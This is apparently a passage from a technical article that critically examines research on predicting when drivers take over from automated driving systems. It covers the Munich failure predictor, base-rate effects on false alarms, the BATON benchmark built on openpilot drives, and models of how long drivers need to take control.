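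3. One model learned from the car's state, which consists of its speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn, recorded ten times a second. This model was an LSTM, a type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step, and it gave a failure probability for each three-second window.
4. A separate model learned from the front camera. The researchers took four grey images one second apart and subtracted neighbouring images from each other, which leaves mainly the things that moved. They stacked the three results like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph, so that they could reuse an image classifier that had already learned from ordinary photographs.
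5. The system averaged the two models' failure probabilities. It also smoothed the output over the last three seconds, so that a single odd reading would not set off a warning.

None of these steps requires access to the driving software, which is why the researchers describe the car as a black box. The labels come from what happened on the road, so the predictor can flag situations in which the software is wrong despite high confidence. But somebody has to record months of failures first, and a new version of the software may fail in different places.

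The seven-second figure comes from the experiment's design. Each clip starts ten seconds before the disengagement, and the model needs three seconds of data before it can give a full prediction. We can't tell from this experiment whether the same signs were already present a minute earlier. Still, the driver has almost certainly not begun to act seven seconds ahead, so the model does anticipate the disengagement.

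Manual disengagements also may not have been necessary. BMW's safety drivers took over when they judged a situation too dangerous or complex, so their takeovers are better evidence of need than those of commuters who want to go slightly faster. Kuhn acknowledges that not every one of them prevented a crash. Automatic disengagements are different because predicting them partly means predicting when the car will break one of its own safety rules.

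### What the 14 hours and the 85% refer to

According to the thesis, the data set consists of 2,549 failure clips and 2,549 success clips, each ten seconds long. The clips came from six months of test drives and add up to 14.2 hours, which explains the 14 hours of autonomous driving described in the December 2020 paper. The press release mentions around 2,500 situations in which the driver had to intervene. Dividing that number by 14 hours gives about three interventions a minute, but this figure reflects only the decision to make half of the clips failures. The real rate of disengagements can't be worked out from these numbers.

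The 85% is also ambiguous, because it could be the share of all clips classified correctly or the share of failures caught. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of more than 85% seven seconds ahead, at a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that the system wrongly flags a fifth of the quiet clips. When half the clips are failures, accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of quiet clips left alone. An accuracy of 85% would therefore mean that the system caught 90% of the failures, whereas catching 85% of them would give an accuracy of 82.5%. I lean towards reading the 85% as the share of failures caught, because the thesis words its own later result that way, but the choice makes little difference below. The press release left out the false positive rate.

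*Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2021) extended the team's method further, using the path that the car planned to drive over the next three seconds. Before a disengagement, these plans often changed from one moment to the next. In one example, the car kept planning a lane change, with increasingly sharp turns, but never made it. As in *Arguing Machines*, the warning sign is disagreement, but here it is between one system's plans at different times.

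| Published | Input | Recordings | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2020 | Car's state, number of detected objects | Three months of test drives | Over 80% accuracy up to seven seconds ahead |
| December 2020 | Car's state, camera | 14 hours of clips | Over 85% seven seconds ahead, 20% false positives |
| July 2021 | Planned paths | Over 2,600 disengagements in more than six months | Over 3% better than earlier methods using simple data |
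| 2022 (thesis) | Car's state, camera, planned paths | 2,624 disengagements | Over 86% of failures seven seconds ahead, under 15% false positives |

For comparison, Kuhn rebuilt two older methods on the BMW data. One was *Arguing Machines*, and the other trained five copies of a steering network and treated the spread of their outputs as a sign of trouble. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random failure window scores higher than a random quiet one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Arguing Machines* reached 0.578 and the five networks 0.635, compared with 0.846 for the state model and 0.917 for the best camera model.

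*Arguing Machines* was only 57% accurate here, compared with 90.4% on the Tesla data. The roads may explain some of the drop. Autopilot was a motorway system at the time, while a disengagement in a city can have little to do with the steering angle. Kuhn also points out that the comparison is uneven, because the older methods need no recorded failures and the Munich models learned from about 2,000 of them.

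A less flattering explanation for the Munich results is that the models learned to recognise difficult places. The cars drove more slowly in the failure clips, and the state model typically misclassified slow clips in which nothing happened and fast clips that ended in a disengagement. Kuhn concluded that it had learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure. According to the December 2020 abstract, the camera model likewise detects "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections".

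The success clips are a random sample of all undisturbed driving, so the predictor can earn a good part of its score just by telling crowded intersections from open roads. A harder test would compare takeovers at an intersection with undisturbed drives through the same intersection. Drivers might still value a warning of difficult places ahead, but a map could provide much of that.

### Seventy-two false alarms an hour

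Suppose a car disengages once an hour, and a predictor scores one window every ten seconds. That makes 360 windows an hour, of which 359 are quiet. With a false positive rate of 20%, the predictor gives 0.2 × 359, or about 72, false alarms an hour. With a recall of 85%, it gives 0.85 correct warnings. The share of warnings that are right is

0.85 / (0.85 + 71.8) ≈ 1.2%.

On the evenly split clips, the same predictor's warnings are right 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.20) = 81% of the time. Only the base rate has changed:

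| How often the car disengages | False alarms per hour | Share of warnings that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In half of all windows, as in the clips | 36 | 81% |
| 15 times an hour, as in the Autopilot data | 69 | 16% |
| Once an hour | 72 | 1.2% |
| Once in 960 hours | 72 | 0.001% |

The last row roughly matches Waymo's 2025 disengagement rate in California, assuming the car averages 20 miles an hour. At that rate, the predictor would give about 69,000 false alarms for every disengagement. A predictor with a fixed false positive rate becomes less useful as the car drives better.

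A driver might notice fewer than 72 separate alarms, because crawling through a busy intersection would probably set off one long warning instead of several short ones. But the warning would still be on for about 12 minutes in every hour. With the thesis's better figures, 86% recall and 15% false positives, the count falls to 54 an hour and the share of correct warnings rises to 1.6%.

For half of the warnings to be right at 85% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.24%, roughly 85 times lower than the reported 20%. Engineers can lower this rate by raising the warning threshold, but the predictor then catches fewer failures. The Munich test set is too small to show how many fewer, because 0.24% of its 255 quiet clips is less than one clip. BATON, a later study of everyday driving by Wang and colleagues, found that models limited to one false alarm an hour anticipated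 at most 2% of takeovers.

### Correcting a probability for the base rate

Balanced training data also inflate the predicted probabilities, much as giving takeovers extra weight does. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) explains that engineers can undo this if they know how much they changed the share of failures in the data.

Suppose they keep every failure window but only a fraction k of the quiet ones. The odds of failure in the training data are then 1/k times the odds on the road, so they need to multiply the model's odds by k. If q is the model's output and p the corrected probability,

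p / (1 − p) = k × q / (1 − q), which rearranges to p = kq / (1 − q + kq).

*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) credits this version of the formula to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, who derived it in 2015, and cites related solutions from 2001 and 2002.

An hour with one failure has 359 quiet windows, and an even split keeps only one of them, so k = 1/359. An output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 359 gives odds of about 0.011, or a probability of about 1.1%. This is close to the 1.2% above because 81% of the warnings on balanced clips were right, which is nearly the same as the 0.8 used here.

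After the correction, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 1/360, or 0.28%. Under the rule from the first section, warning at that level is justified only if a missed case is at least 359 times as bad as a needless warning. That ratio might be defensible if every disengagement prevented a crash. If a miss is only seven times as bad, the real probability must reach 12.5%, which requires an output above 0.98. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it cannot improve the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms.

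The formula is exact only if the model is calibrated on the balanced data. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* notes that the formula does not account for a model's errors. If 60% of the balanced windows with an output of 0.8 end in a disengagement, the corrected probability should be 0.4%, but if 90% do, it should be 2.4%. The Munich system averages the outputs of several models and then smooths them over time. The result may not be calibrated even if each model is, so engineers would have to check its calibration on held-out drives.

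The sampling must also change only the class proportions. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the correction on models trained with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones. The correction did not repair the models' calibration. The Munich team avoided this problem by picking quiet clips at random.

The value of k must be calculated from the full record of driving, and it changes with the car. If an update halves the rate of disengagements to one every two hours, the same output of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 0.55%. This figure assumes that the remaining failures resemble the old ones, but an update is more likely to fix some kinds of failure and leave others. If it does, the model needs new recordings as well as a new base rate.

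## Anticipating takeovers in everyday driving: the BATON benchmark and openpilot

The Munich models learned from safety drivers in prototypes. Schwager and colleagues point out that drivers of ordinary cars mostly take over on their own initiative, yet most research concerns takeovers that the system requests. BATON, the benchmark of everyday drives, covers takeovers that drivers initiate. Its models predict takeovers fairly well when they receive signals from the pedals and the steering wheel. Without those signals, and with input that ends one second before the driver acts, they do little better than guessing.

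### Recordings from 173 drivers

The recordings come from people who use openpilot, open-source driver assistance software from comma.ai. It runs on a small device behind the windscreen, connected to the car's internal network, and can steer and control the speed while the driver supervises. The device films the road and the cabin. It also logs the car's speed, steering and pedals, the distance to the car ahead, and estimates of whether the driver is distracted. To protect privacy, Wang and colleagues replaced the GPS position with descriptions such as the type of road and the distance to the next ramp or intersection.

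By July 2026 the collection held 204.9 hours of driving from 173 drivers. The researchers froze a subset of 162.1 hours so that results stay comparable as the collection grows. This subset contains 1,793 takeovers by 150 drivers. Five of these drivers account for 31% of the hours, and 80 recorded less than half an hour each.

BATON counts assistance as active if either the steering assistance or the cruise control is on, and a takeover occurs when both are off. A driver who brakes and cancels the cruise control while the steering assistance stays on therefore does not count as taking over. Before filtering out brief flickers, the researchers counted 2,224 switch-offs. Both functions went off together in only 244 of them (11%), and in the rest only one had been running.

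To test forecasts over the next three seconds, the researchers took a five-second window of data every half second in the run-up to a takeover but only every two seconds elsewhere, and they limited how many windows from each drive did not precede a takeover. As a result, 12% of the test windows precede a takeover, compared with about 1.1% of the time in real driving. The test set has 217 takeovers in about 16 monitored hours, or 13.5 an hour, so the three seconds before each one add up to about 40 seconds an hour. A car using probabilities learned from these windows would first need to correct them for the lower base rate in real driving, as in the Munich case.

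In the main test, none of the drivers appear in the training data. Almost every driver has their own car, so most of the test cars don't appear in it either.

### How the answer leaks into the inputs

*Label leakage* means that a model's inputs give away the event it is supposed to forecast. An early version of BATON had an obvious leak, because the inputs included variables that showed whether the assistance was on. XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, reached an AUPRC of 0.653 for takeovers with these inputs. Wang and colleagues now describe that result as inflated by leakage. After they removed four control variables, the same kind of model scored about 0.48. For the opposite event, when a driver switches the assistance on, the score fell from 0.631 to 0.236. (The collection also grew between the two versions, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.)

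The driver's own action is a less obvious leak, because a model that receives the brake signal can "predict" a takeover that the driver has already begun. BATON dates a takeover from the moment the assistance switches off, but in ADAS-TO, the collection of clips that Wang and Zhou analysed, the driver acted first in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. This is partly due to the software's design. According to comma.ai's *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, pressing the brake must always cancel openpilot's control immediately, so the press causes the switch-off.

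Wang and colleagues therefore test takeover prediction in two ways. In *detection*, the model receives the pedal and steering signals, and its windows run up to the switch-off. In *anticipation*, the researchers hide six signals that record the driver's use of the brake, accelerator and steering wheel. They also look for the driver's first input in the three seconds before the switch-off, and keep only windows that end at least one second before that input.

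This cut-off is needed even when the signals are hidden, because the car's motion also reveals what the driver is doing. A model that received only video still scored 0.307 in detection, while a different video-only model scored 0.039 in anticipation.

| | Detection | Anticipation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedal and steering signals | Included | Hidden |
| Latest end of a window before a takeover | At the switch-off | One second before the driver's first input |
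| Takeovers in the test | 217 | 92 |
| Base rate | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| AUPRC, XGBoost on vehicle signals | About 0.48 | 0.056 |
| AUPRC, with the driver's posture added | 0.514 | 0.070 |
| Recall at one false alarm an hour | 28% | 0% (2% with posture) |

Part of the fall in AUPRC from 0.48 to 0.056 comes from the drop in the base rate from 0.120 to 0.035. At the lower base rate, a precision of 0.056 means that a flagged window has about 1.6 times the usual odds of preceding a takeover. The same odds ratio at a base rate of 0.120 would give a precision of about 0.18. This conversion is rough, since AUPRC averages precision over many thresholds, but it suggests that the fall would still be large if the base rate had stayed the same.

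Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is easier to relate to driving. The researchers raised the warning threshold until the model gave one false alarm per hour, then counted the takeovers it still caught. In detection, it caught 61 of 217, or nearly four correct warnings for each false one. In anticipation, the best model caught two of 92, so over the 16-hour test a driver would have had two correct warnings and about 16 false alarms.

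Even detection works poorly for some important takeovers. When only the steering assistance had been running, the model detected 79% of takeovers at its usual threshold. When steering and speed control switched off together, it detected 30%. The driver has the most to do in these full takeovers, but the overall score barely reflects how often the model misses them.

### When the driver's input began

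The detection model's correct warnings came a median of three seconds before the switch-off, the longest lead time the test allows. This suggests anticipation, and driver input that began before the switch-off is unlikely to explain it. Wang and Zhou found that such input began a median of only 0.08 seconds earlier, and BATON's windows are half a second apart, so most windows would end before the input began.

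This seems to be because many drivers in BATON were already using the wheel or the pedals. Wang and colleagues repeated the anticipation test with different gaps between the end of the window and the driver's first input. Of the 217 takeovers, 96 still had a usable window with a half-second gap, and 76 did with a two-second gap. So in about 121 takeovers, the first recorded input came at least 2.5 seconds before the switch-off. In 76 it came within the last second or not at all, and only about 20 fall in between.

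Most of the 121 drivers were probably already pressing on the wheel or the accelerator when the three-second search began. If their inputs had started at random times, more of the starts should fall in the middle of the search period. Wang and Zhou would often have recorded a later start for the same behaviour, because they counted steering only when the wheel turned faster than 2° per second and did not count the accelerator.

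Some of those early inputs may have been the start of a takeover, but others may have been ordinary supervision, such as a firm hand on the wheel. Where they were supervision, the filter discards takeovers that had not yet begun. The anticipation test covers only the 42% of takeovers that remain, and the discarded ones could be easier or harder to foresee.

### openpilot's own forecast

openpilot already contains a takeover forecast. Its driving model is a neural network that plans a path from images of the road. The same network estimates how likely a person is to press the brake, press the accelerator or override the steering within the next few seconds. It learns to do this from recorded drives, which contain both the images and what the driver did afterwards, so nobody has to label the moments by hand.

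These estimates can be combined into a single probability of disengagement. If the chances of braking, accelerating and steering within four seconds are 10%, 5% and 5%, and the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 19%.

comma.ai uses the network's pedal forecasts for other purposes than takeover warnings. If the network expects that a human driver would not accelerate, for example on the approach to a traffic light, openpilot holds back too. Its braking forecasts also help to set how strictly the system monitors the driver's attention. A forecast can be useful for such gentle adjustments even if it would make a poor alarm, because a wrong one costs little.

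Wang and colleagues recovered openpilot's forecasts from the original logs of 26 drives, five of which were in the test set. For each five-second window, they took the highest forecast probability of a disengagement within four seconds. These forecasts detected takeovers with an AUPRC of 0.293, compared with 0.771 for XGBoost on the same 1,458 windows, 12% of which preceded a takeover.

The comparison favors XGBoost, which received the driver's pedal and steering signals, while openpilot's network works mainly from the road images. A fairer reference is the video-only model's score of 0.307 on the full test set, where the base rate is almost the same. By that standard, openpilot's forecast performs about as well as one would expect from a model that relies on camera images.

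Other details of the test may have lowered its score. Its forecasts cover four seconds while the labels cover three, and the highest value in a window may refer to a moment that has already passed. In nearly all of BATON's drives, openpilot only steered and the car's own cruise control managed the speed, so drivers who braked were often reacting to the cruise control rather than to openpilot. The anticipation test would have removed XGBoost's main advantage, but only three takeovers on these drives qualify for it.

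### Closing too fast on the car ahead

BATON pools takeovers of every kind. Wang and Zhou looked more closely at one kind, in which the driver's car is closing on another car. They measured *looming*, the inverse of the time to collision. In the drive described at the start of the first section, the gap was 24 metres and the closing speed was 6 m/s, so looming was 6/24 = 0.25 per second.

From 822 takeovers after which the driver kept following the same car, they fitted a formula for how hard people brake:

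braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^(−0.22) × looming,

where v is the speed in metres per second and s is the gap in metres. The driver's response lags by about a third of a second. At 20 m/s and a gap of 24 metres, the formula gives about 3.7 m/s². This is nearly five times the steady 0.75 m/s² that would just avoid contact, so an assistance system could be in full control of the situation and still brake much later or more gently than the driver would.

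Wang and Zhou then used the formula to estimate what a human driver would have done over the last second of assisted driving. Suppose the assisted car and the car ahead both held their speed during that second, so the gap shrank from 30 metres to 24 and the looming ended at 0.25. A human driver might have slowed by 2 m/s in the same time, which would have left a gap of 25 metres, a closing speed of 4 m/s and a looming of 0.16. The difference between the two looming values, here 0.09 per second, is the *excess looming*.

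The main analysis covers 1,887 episodes in which the car began to close on the one ahead, 308 of which ended in a disengagement within three seconds. For every 0.01 of excess looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. The invented drive is an extreme case, since the excess was below 0.015 in nine out of ten quarter-second intervals. The odds were about 22% higher at 0.015 than in a typical interval. A disengagement followed 1.8% of all intervals, so this is roughly a change in probability from 1.8% to 2.2%.

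Excess looming adds little to a forecast that already uses ordinary looming, closing speed and similar measures. It raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.756 to 0.765. A tree-based model given the recent history of these measures did about as well without it.

These findings qualify BATON's negative result. The association stayed the same when Wang and Zhou timed the event from the driver's first press of a pedal instead of the switch-off, so the driver's own braking does not explain it. At least when the gap is closing, the data contain some information about a takeover before the driver touches a pedal. BATON could easily miss this. Wang and Zhou's analysis included only 2,031 of the 16,446 takeovers in ADAS-TO, or 12%, as cases where the car was still closing on another at the switch-off. The same share of BATON's 92 would be about 11 takeovers, too few to affect the overall score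 much.

It is less clear whether this information is enough for a useful warning. When the threshold was set to give a false alarm in about 5% of the comparison episodes, the model caught 48% of the disengagements, and 29% at least one second ahead. We can't compare this directly with BATON, because the false alarm rate here is a share of episodes, not a number per hour. A 5% rate would mean one false alarm an hour for a driver who closes on another car 20 times an hour without taking over, and five for a driver who does so 100 times an hour.

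The episodes that BATON compares with takeovers were calmer than ordinary driving. Wang and Zhou drew them from stretches with no driver input, at least a minute away from any disengagement. The cars in them were also typically moving faster at the start (22.5 m/s, against 17.2 m/s before takeovers). Telling the two groups apart may therefore be easier than picking out takeovers from a whole drive. Adding excess looming to BATON's models would probably not help much, since they already received the car's speed and the distance to the car ahead. It might help to test separately the takeovers that happened while that distance was shrinking.

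### How firm is the negative result?

The models caught two of the 92 test takeovers, a recall of 2%, but with so few takeovers the true recall could be as high as about 8%. The gap between detection and anticipation is still too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also scored each takeover once, by its highest-scoring window, and resampled the test takeovers to see how far the AUPRC could vary. With posture included, the 95% range was 0.025 to 0.065 for anticipation and 0.343 to 0.474 for detection. On a second set of drives with 160 takeovers, anticipation reached an AUPRC of 0.102 at a base rate of 0.039. The researchers had used those drives to tune the models, so that score is, if anything, too high.

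Wang and colleagues also tried to improve anticipation with better models. Extending the history from five seconds to a minute raised the score from 0.056 to 0.068. They also trained a "teacher" model that received the pedal signals, then trained a second model to imitate its predictions without those signals. The second model scored 0.070, the same as the simpler model with posture. Because similar methods worked for detection, they conclude that the data lack the information needed for anticipation.

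That is plausible, but the problem could also be too little data. Only about 730 takeovers in the whole benchmark pass the anticipation filter, and the model in the teacher experiment had more than 13 million parameters. The researchers estimate that the collection would have to grow to between 500 and 550 hours to provide 300 test takeovers. It recently grew by 76 hours in three months, and at that pace reaching the target would take about another year.

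In BATON, 96% of transitions came from cars in which openpilot handles the steering and the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control handles the speed. This shared setup makes the labels consistent, but the result may not apply to other systems, which fail in other situations and respond differently to the driver's input. ADAS-TO could help check this, since factory systems were in control in about two-thirds of its clips, but it has no cabin video and so could not test the contribution of posture.

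BATON also lacks some signals that might reveal a driver's intentions. Its cabin camera provides a rough posture twice a second and an estimate of distraction, but the benchmark has no precise gaze tracking or physiological data such as heart rate. Gaze could be useful because a driver who plans to leave the motorway may check a mirror several seconds before touching the controls. Including posture raised the anticipation score slightly, so better measurements of the driver might also help, but we don't know how much.

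The driver's destination may be even more valuable. Yang, McKerral and colleagues, in *Takeover Context Matters* (2023), grouped 739 takeovers by drivers of Teslas and Cadillacs. Drivers who braked at normal motorway speed were often about to take an exit or reach another place where they could foresee having to slow down. BATON includes the distance to the next ramp but not whether the driver means to use it. A car with an active navigation route could predict many of these planned takeovers without monitoring the driver's eyes or heartbeat, although few of these takeovers would call for a warning.

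Familiarity with the driver seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues trained on a person's earlier driving and tested on their later driving, the takeover detection score rose only from 0.48 to 0.53. The same change nearly doubled the score for switching the assistance on, which is much more a matter of habit.

One result from *ADAS-TO* seems to contradict BATON. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 285 takeovers with very small safety margins from an earlier release of the collection. For each takeover, they gave a vision-language model, which can interpret images and text together, three frames from the five seconds before the driver acted. In 59.3% of the cases, the model found a useful visual cue, such as a red light or the brake lights of the car in front, at least three seconds before the driver acted.

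But the researchers applied the model only to moments that ended in a takeover, so the 59.3% has no corresponding false-alarm rate. Red lights and brake lights are also visible at many moments when nobody takes over. BATON includes a test closer to a warning system's task, in which vision-language models had to pick out the windows before takeovers from a sample with many quiet ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an AUPRC of 0.202 at a base rate of 0.120, even though the test allowed windows after the driver had begun to act. These models had no training for the task and received three frames per camera. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, but they would still have to deal with the fact that most visible hazards don't lead to a takeover.

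### Why the Munich predictor looked better

The Munich researchers reported catching about 85% of failures seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate of 20%. BATON's best model catches almost no takeovers one to three seconds ahead. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since the Munich team had about 2,500 failure clips and BATON has 1,793 takeovers. Leakage from the driver's action doesn't explain it either, because such leakage is very unlikely seven seconds ahead.

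The base rate explains part of the difference. If half of BATON's windows preceded a takeover, as in the Munich clips, its best anticipation score of 0.070 would correspond to a precision of very roughly 67%, which sounds respectable. We can also convert in the other direction. At BATON's base rate of 3.5%, the share of the Munich predictor's warnings that are right would be

0.035 × 0.85 / (0.035 × 0.85 + 0.965 × 0.20) ≈ 13%.

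This is still almost twice BATON's best average precision, even though the Munich predictor catches most of the failures, which usually lowers precision. So the base rate can't fully explain the difference.

The timing rules probably matter too. In the Munich data, every window in the ten seconds before a disengagement counted as a failure. In BATON, a warning is correct only in the last three seconds before a takeover. If a car enters a crowded intersection and the driver takes over eight seconds later, a model that recognises crowded intersections and warns immediately is correct under the Munich rule but raises a false alarm under BATON's.

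The choice of quiet driving also favours the Munich models, because much of their score could come from distinguishing difficult places from easy ones. BATON allows at most 90 quiet windows per takeover from each drive, so all its quiet windows come from drives that also contain takeovers, often on similar roads with the same driver. This leaves fewer easy distinctions for a model to exploit.

Finally, the takeovers had different causes. The Munich disengagements, whether by a safety driver or by the car's own safety system, depended largely on what was happening around the car, which its sensors can measure. An everyday driver may take over to reach an exit or go a little faster, and the reason may not appear in the data.

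To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could cut BATON's drives into ten-second clips, half ending in a takeover and half drawn from all undisturbed driving, and train a Munich-style model on them. If its accuracy came close to the Munich figure, the scoring and the choice of clips would account for most of the gap. If it stayed far below, the more likely explanation would be that everyday drivers' takeovers are harder to predict than those of safety drivers in a prototype.

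## Predicting how long a driver needs: simulator and road studies

Unlike the drivers in BATON, a driver at Level 3 may have to take over at the car's request, so the car needs a forecast of how long the driver would take to respond and how well the driver would then control the car. Rangesh, Deo and colleagues (2021), in *Take-over Time Prediction for Autonomous Driving in the Real-World*, write the decision as a rule. The car can hand over if

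takeover time + ε < time to collision,

where ε is the time the driver needs to understand the scene and steer or brake. If the condition fails, the car should come to a smooth stop by itself. The takeover time is the harder term to estimate, because it varies a lot even between people who are doing the same thing.

### Watching the driver's eyes, hands and feet

Rangesh and colleagues, a team from the University of California San Diego and Toyota, had 89 people drive a Tesla Model S for about an hour each on a fixed stretch of road. While Autopilot was on, the drivers texted, read, counted coins or did something else until an alarm sounded at a random moment and they took control. This produced 1,375 takeovers. The researchers marked in the video when the driver's eyes were on the road, when the hands were on the wheel and when a foot was on a pedal. They defined the takeover time as the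 latest of the three.

Their model first uses image-recognition networks to turn the pictures from the cabin cameras into a list of features. These include the probability that the driver is looking at the lap or a mirror, what each hand is doing and holding, how far each hand is from the wheel, and whether the foot is near a pedal. An LSTM, the kind of sequence-processing network that the Munich team used, then takes in the last two seconds of features and outputs the three times. The best version has a separate LSTM for each of the three times, because eyes return to the road faster than hands return to the wheel.

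Since 1,375 examples are few for a neural network, the team made more by pretending that the alarm had sounded later. If a driver's hands reached the wheel three seconds after the alarm, for example, the driver still needed two seconds when one had passed. Shifting the alarm in steps of a thirtieth of a second produced 47,461 examples, and training on them cut the error on validation data from 0.86 to 0.79 seconds. The gain may be small because the extra examples show the same people in the same takeovers. They also show drivers who are already reacting to an alarm, whereas a system that uses the prediction to determine whether to request a takeover must make it before the driver hears an alarm.

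On the test data, the predicted takeover time was off by an average of 0.91 seconds. The paper's only simple baseline always predicts the longest times in the training data, and its error was 6.2 seconds, which almost any method would beat. A fairer baseline would predict the typical time for each activity, since a car that recognises a phone in the driver's hand could make that prediction. It is also unclear whether the training data included any of the test drivers.

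The researchers expect more data to bring only small improvements, but their figures don't clearly support this. The error fell from 0.98 seconds with 75% of the training data to 0.94 with 90% and 0.91 with all of it, with no sign of levelling off. *Autonomous Vehicles that Alert Humans to Take-Over Controls* (Rangesh, Deo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same team, shows a more serious problem. Errors were larger for activities with longer takeover times, so the predictions were least accurate for the drivers most likely to take over late.

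### Sorting drivers into classes

Other models predict a category instead of a time. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to predict whether a driver will respond to a takeover request, how quickly, and how well. In *Predicting Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020) predicted only whether a takeover would be good or bad.

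| Model and target | Classes | Size of the classes | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepTake, intention | Driver takes over before the hazard, or doesn't | Not reported | 96% |
| DeepTake, time | Under 2.6 s; 2.6 to 6.1 s; over 6.1 s | Not reported | 93% |
| DeepTake, quality | Car moves sideways by 3.5 to 7 m (high), 7 to 10 m (medium), or under 3.5 m (low) | Not reported | 83% |
| Du and colleagues, quality | Good or bad | 719 good, 109 bad | 84.3% |

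DeepTake's data come from 17 people aged 18 to 30 in a basic simulator with a single monitor. Each went through 45 events in about an hour. Of every 15 events, six had a correct alarm, six had a false alarm, and in three the system failed without an alarm. The networks used data from the ten seconds before each event, including eye movements, heart rate, sweating, the driver's current activity and answers to a survey about stress. There were 17 × 45 = 765 events in total. Pakdamanian and colleagues report about two million observations because they count every sensor reading.

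Without the class sizes, we can't tell how much better the networks are than always guessing the most common class. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the final test used new drivers. It describes a random split of the data into training, validation and test sets, but also says that the cross-validation kept each person's data together. If the final split put data from the same driver in both the training and test sets, the survey answers could have served to identify individual drivers, and so how quickly they usually respond.

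Another weakness of the time classes is that the slowest one includes everyone who needed more than 6.1 seconds, although the alarm sounded about 13 seconds before the hazard. Even a perfect classifier would therefore put a driver who needs seven seconds, and would be in time, in the same class as one who needs 14 seconds and would be too late.

Du and colleagues combined two simulator experiments, with 828 usable takeovers by 129 university students, and tested their models on drivers whose data had not been used for training. They labelled a takeover bad if the driver crashed or if any of several measures, such as reaction time or peak acceleration, was unusually poor, generally by more than two standard deviations. They report 719 good takeovers and 109 bad ones. Their best model, a random forest, was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 86.8% for labelling every takeover good.

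The model is better than that comparison suggests. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 64%, with a precision of 64.5% and a recall of 63.9%. These figures fit an accuracy of 84.3% if each is an average over the good and bad classes, whereas figures for the bad takeovers alone would imply an accuracy of about 91%. If they are averages, the model correctly predicted about 39 of the 109 bad takeovers and raised about 60 false alarms. If a missed bad takeover is seven times as harmful as a needless warning, the model's total penalty is 60 + 7 × 70 = 550, compared with 763 for never warning and 719 for always warning.

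Much of this performance came from information about the situation rather than the driver. A model given only the scenario type, traffic density and time available already reached an F1 score of 61%, though its accuracy was lower, at 76%. The labels are also relative, so if nearly every student had been dangerously slow, most of their takeovers would still have counted as good unless they ended in a crash.

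### How widely response times vary

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 129 studies. According to Pakdamanian and colleagues, it found shorter takeover times when the situation was urgent, when the driver was not busy with something like a handheld device, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) gives the range in that analysis as 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The upper end seems to be an average from a study in which the request came with a countdown, so some drivers must have taken longer. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), which studied non-emergency takeovers, individual drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

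How quickly drivers take over depends partly on how much time they have. Rangesh and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers with seven seconds before a hazard responded more slowly than drivers with five, but took over better. Researchers who use times from relaxed handovers will therefore overestimate how long drivers need in an emergency, and they can learn little from emergency times about how long a comfortable takeover would take.

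Measured takeover time also depends on how a study defines being in control. Hwang's (2020) simulator study, *Take-Over Time Modeling and Prediction for Conditional Driving Automation*, counted a takeover from the first clear movement of the steering wheel or a pedal, and the average time was only 1.48 seconds. But in 262 of 404 takeovers (65%), drivers acted before their head was facing the road. These drivers took 1.33 seconds on average, compared with 1.74 for those who faced the road first, so drivers can get a shorter time on this measure by not looking. Under the San Diego definition, timing would have continued until the driver's eyes were on the road.

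### Why an average is the wrong output

Takeover times can't fall below zero but can be very long, so a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a reasonable first model. Suppose the median is 4 seconds and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.6. The mean is 4 × exp(0.6²/2), or about 4.8 seconds. Only 1% of drivers would take longer than 4 × exp(0.6 × 2.33), or about 16 seconds, which is 2.33 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale.

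| Time allowed | Share of drivers who are too late |
| --- | --- |
| 4.0 s (median) | 50% |
| 4.8 s (mean) | 38% |
| 8.6 s | 10% |
| 10 s (a legal minimum that the next section covers) | 6% |
| 16.2 s | 1% |
| 25.5 s | 0.1% |

Suppose that a collision is seven seconds away and the driver needs one second to understand the scene and act. If the forecast is the mean, 4.8 seconds, the rule allows the handover because 4.8 + 1 is less than 7. But the driver has only six seconds to take control, and a quarter of drivers would need longer.

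The car should instead weigh the chance of a late takeover against how bad it would be. If a late takeover is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of lateness exceeds 1%, according to the threshold rule from the first section. It therefore needs the 99th percentile of the takeover time, which is more than three times the mean in this example.

A bell curve fitted to the times themselves would also be dangerously misleading, because it would underestimate how long the slowest drivers need. With the same mean and standard deviation as the lognormal, it would put the 99th percentile at about 12 seconds, but under the lognormal about 3% of drivers would take longer than that.

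The usual way of training a model makes matters worse. The San Diego network learned by minimising the average absolute error, and the prediction that minimises this error is the median. Even if the network had learned perfectly, half of the drivers in any given situation would take longer than its forecast. Engineers can train the same network to predict another percentile by penalising errors in the two directions differently. For a prediction q, an actual time t and a target share τ, the loss is

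τ × (t − q) if t is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − t) if t is below q.

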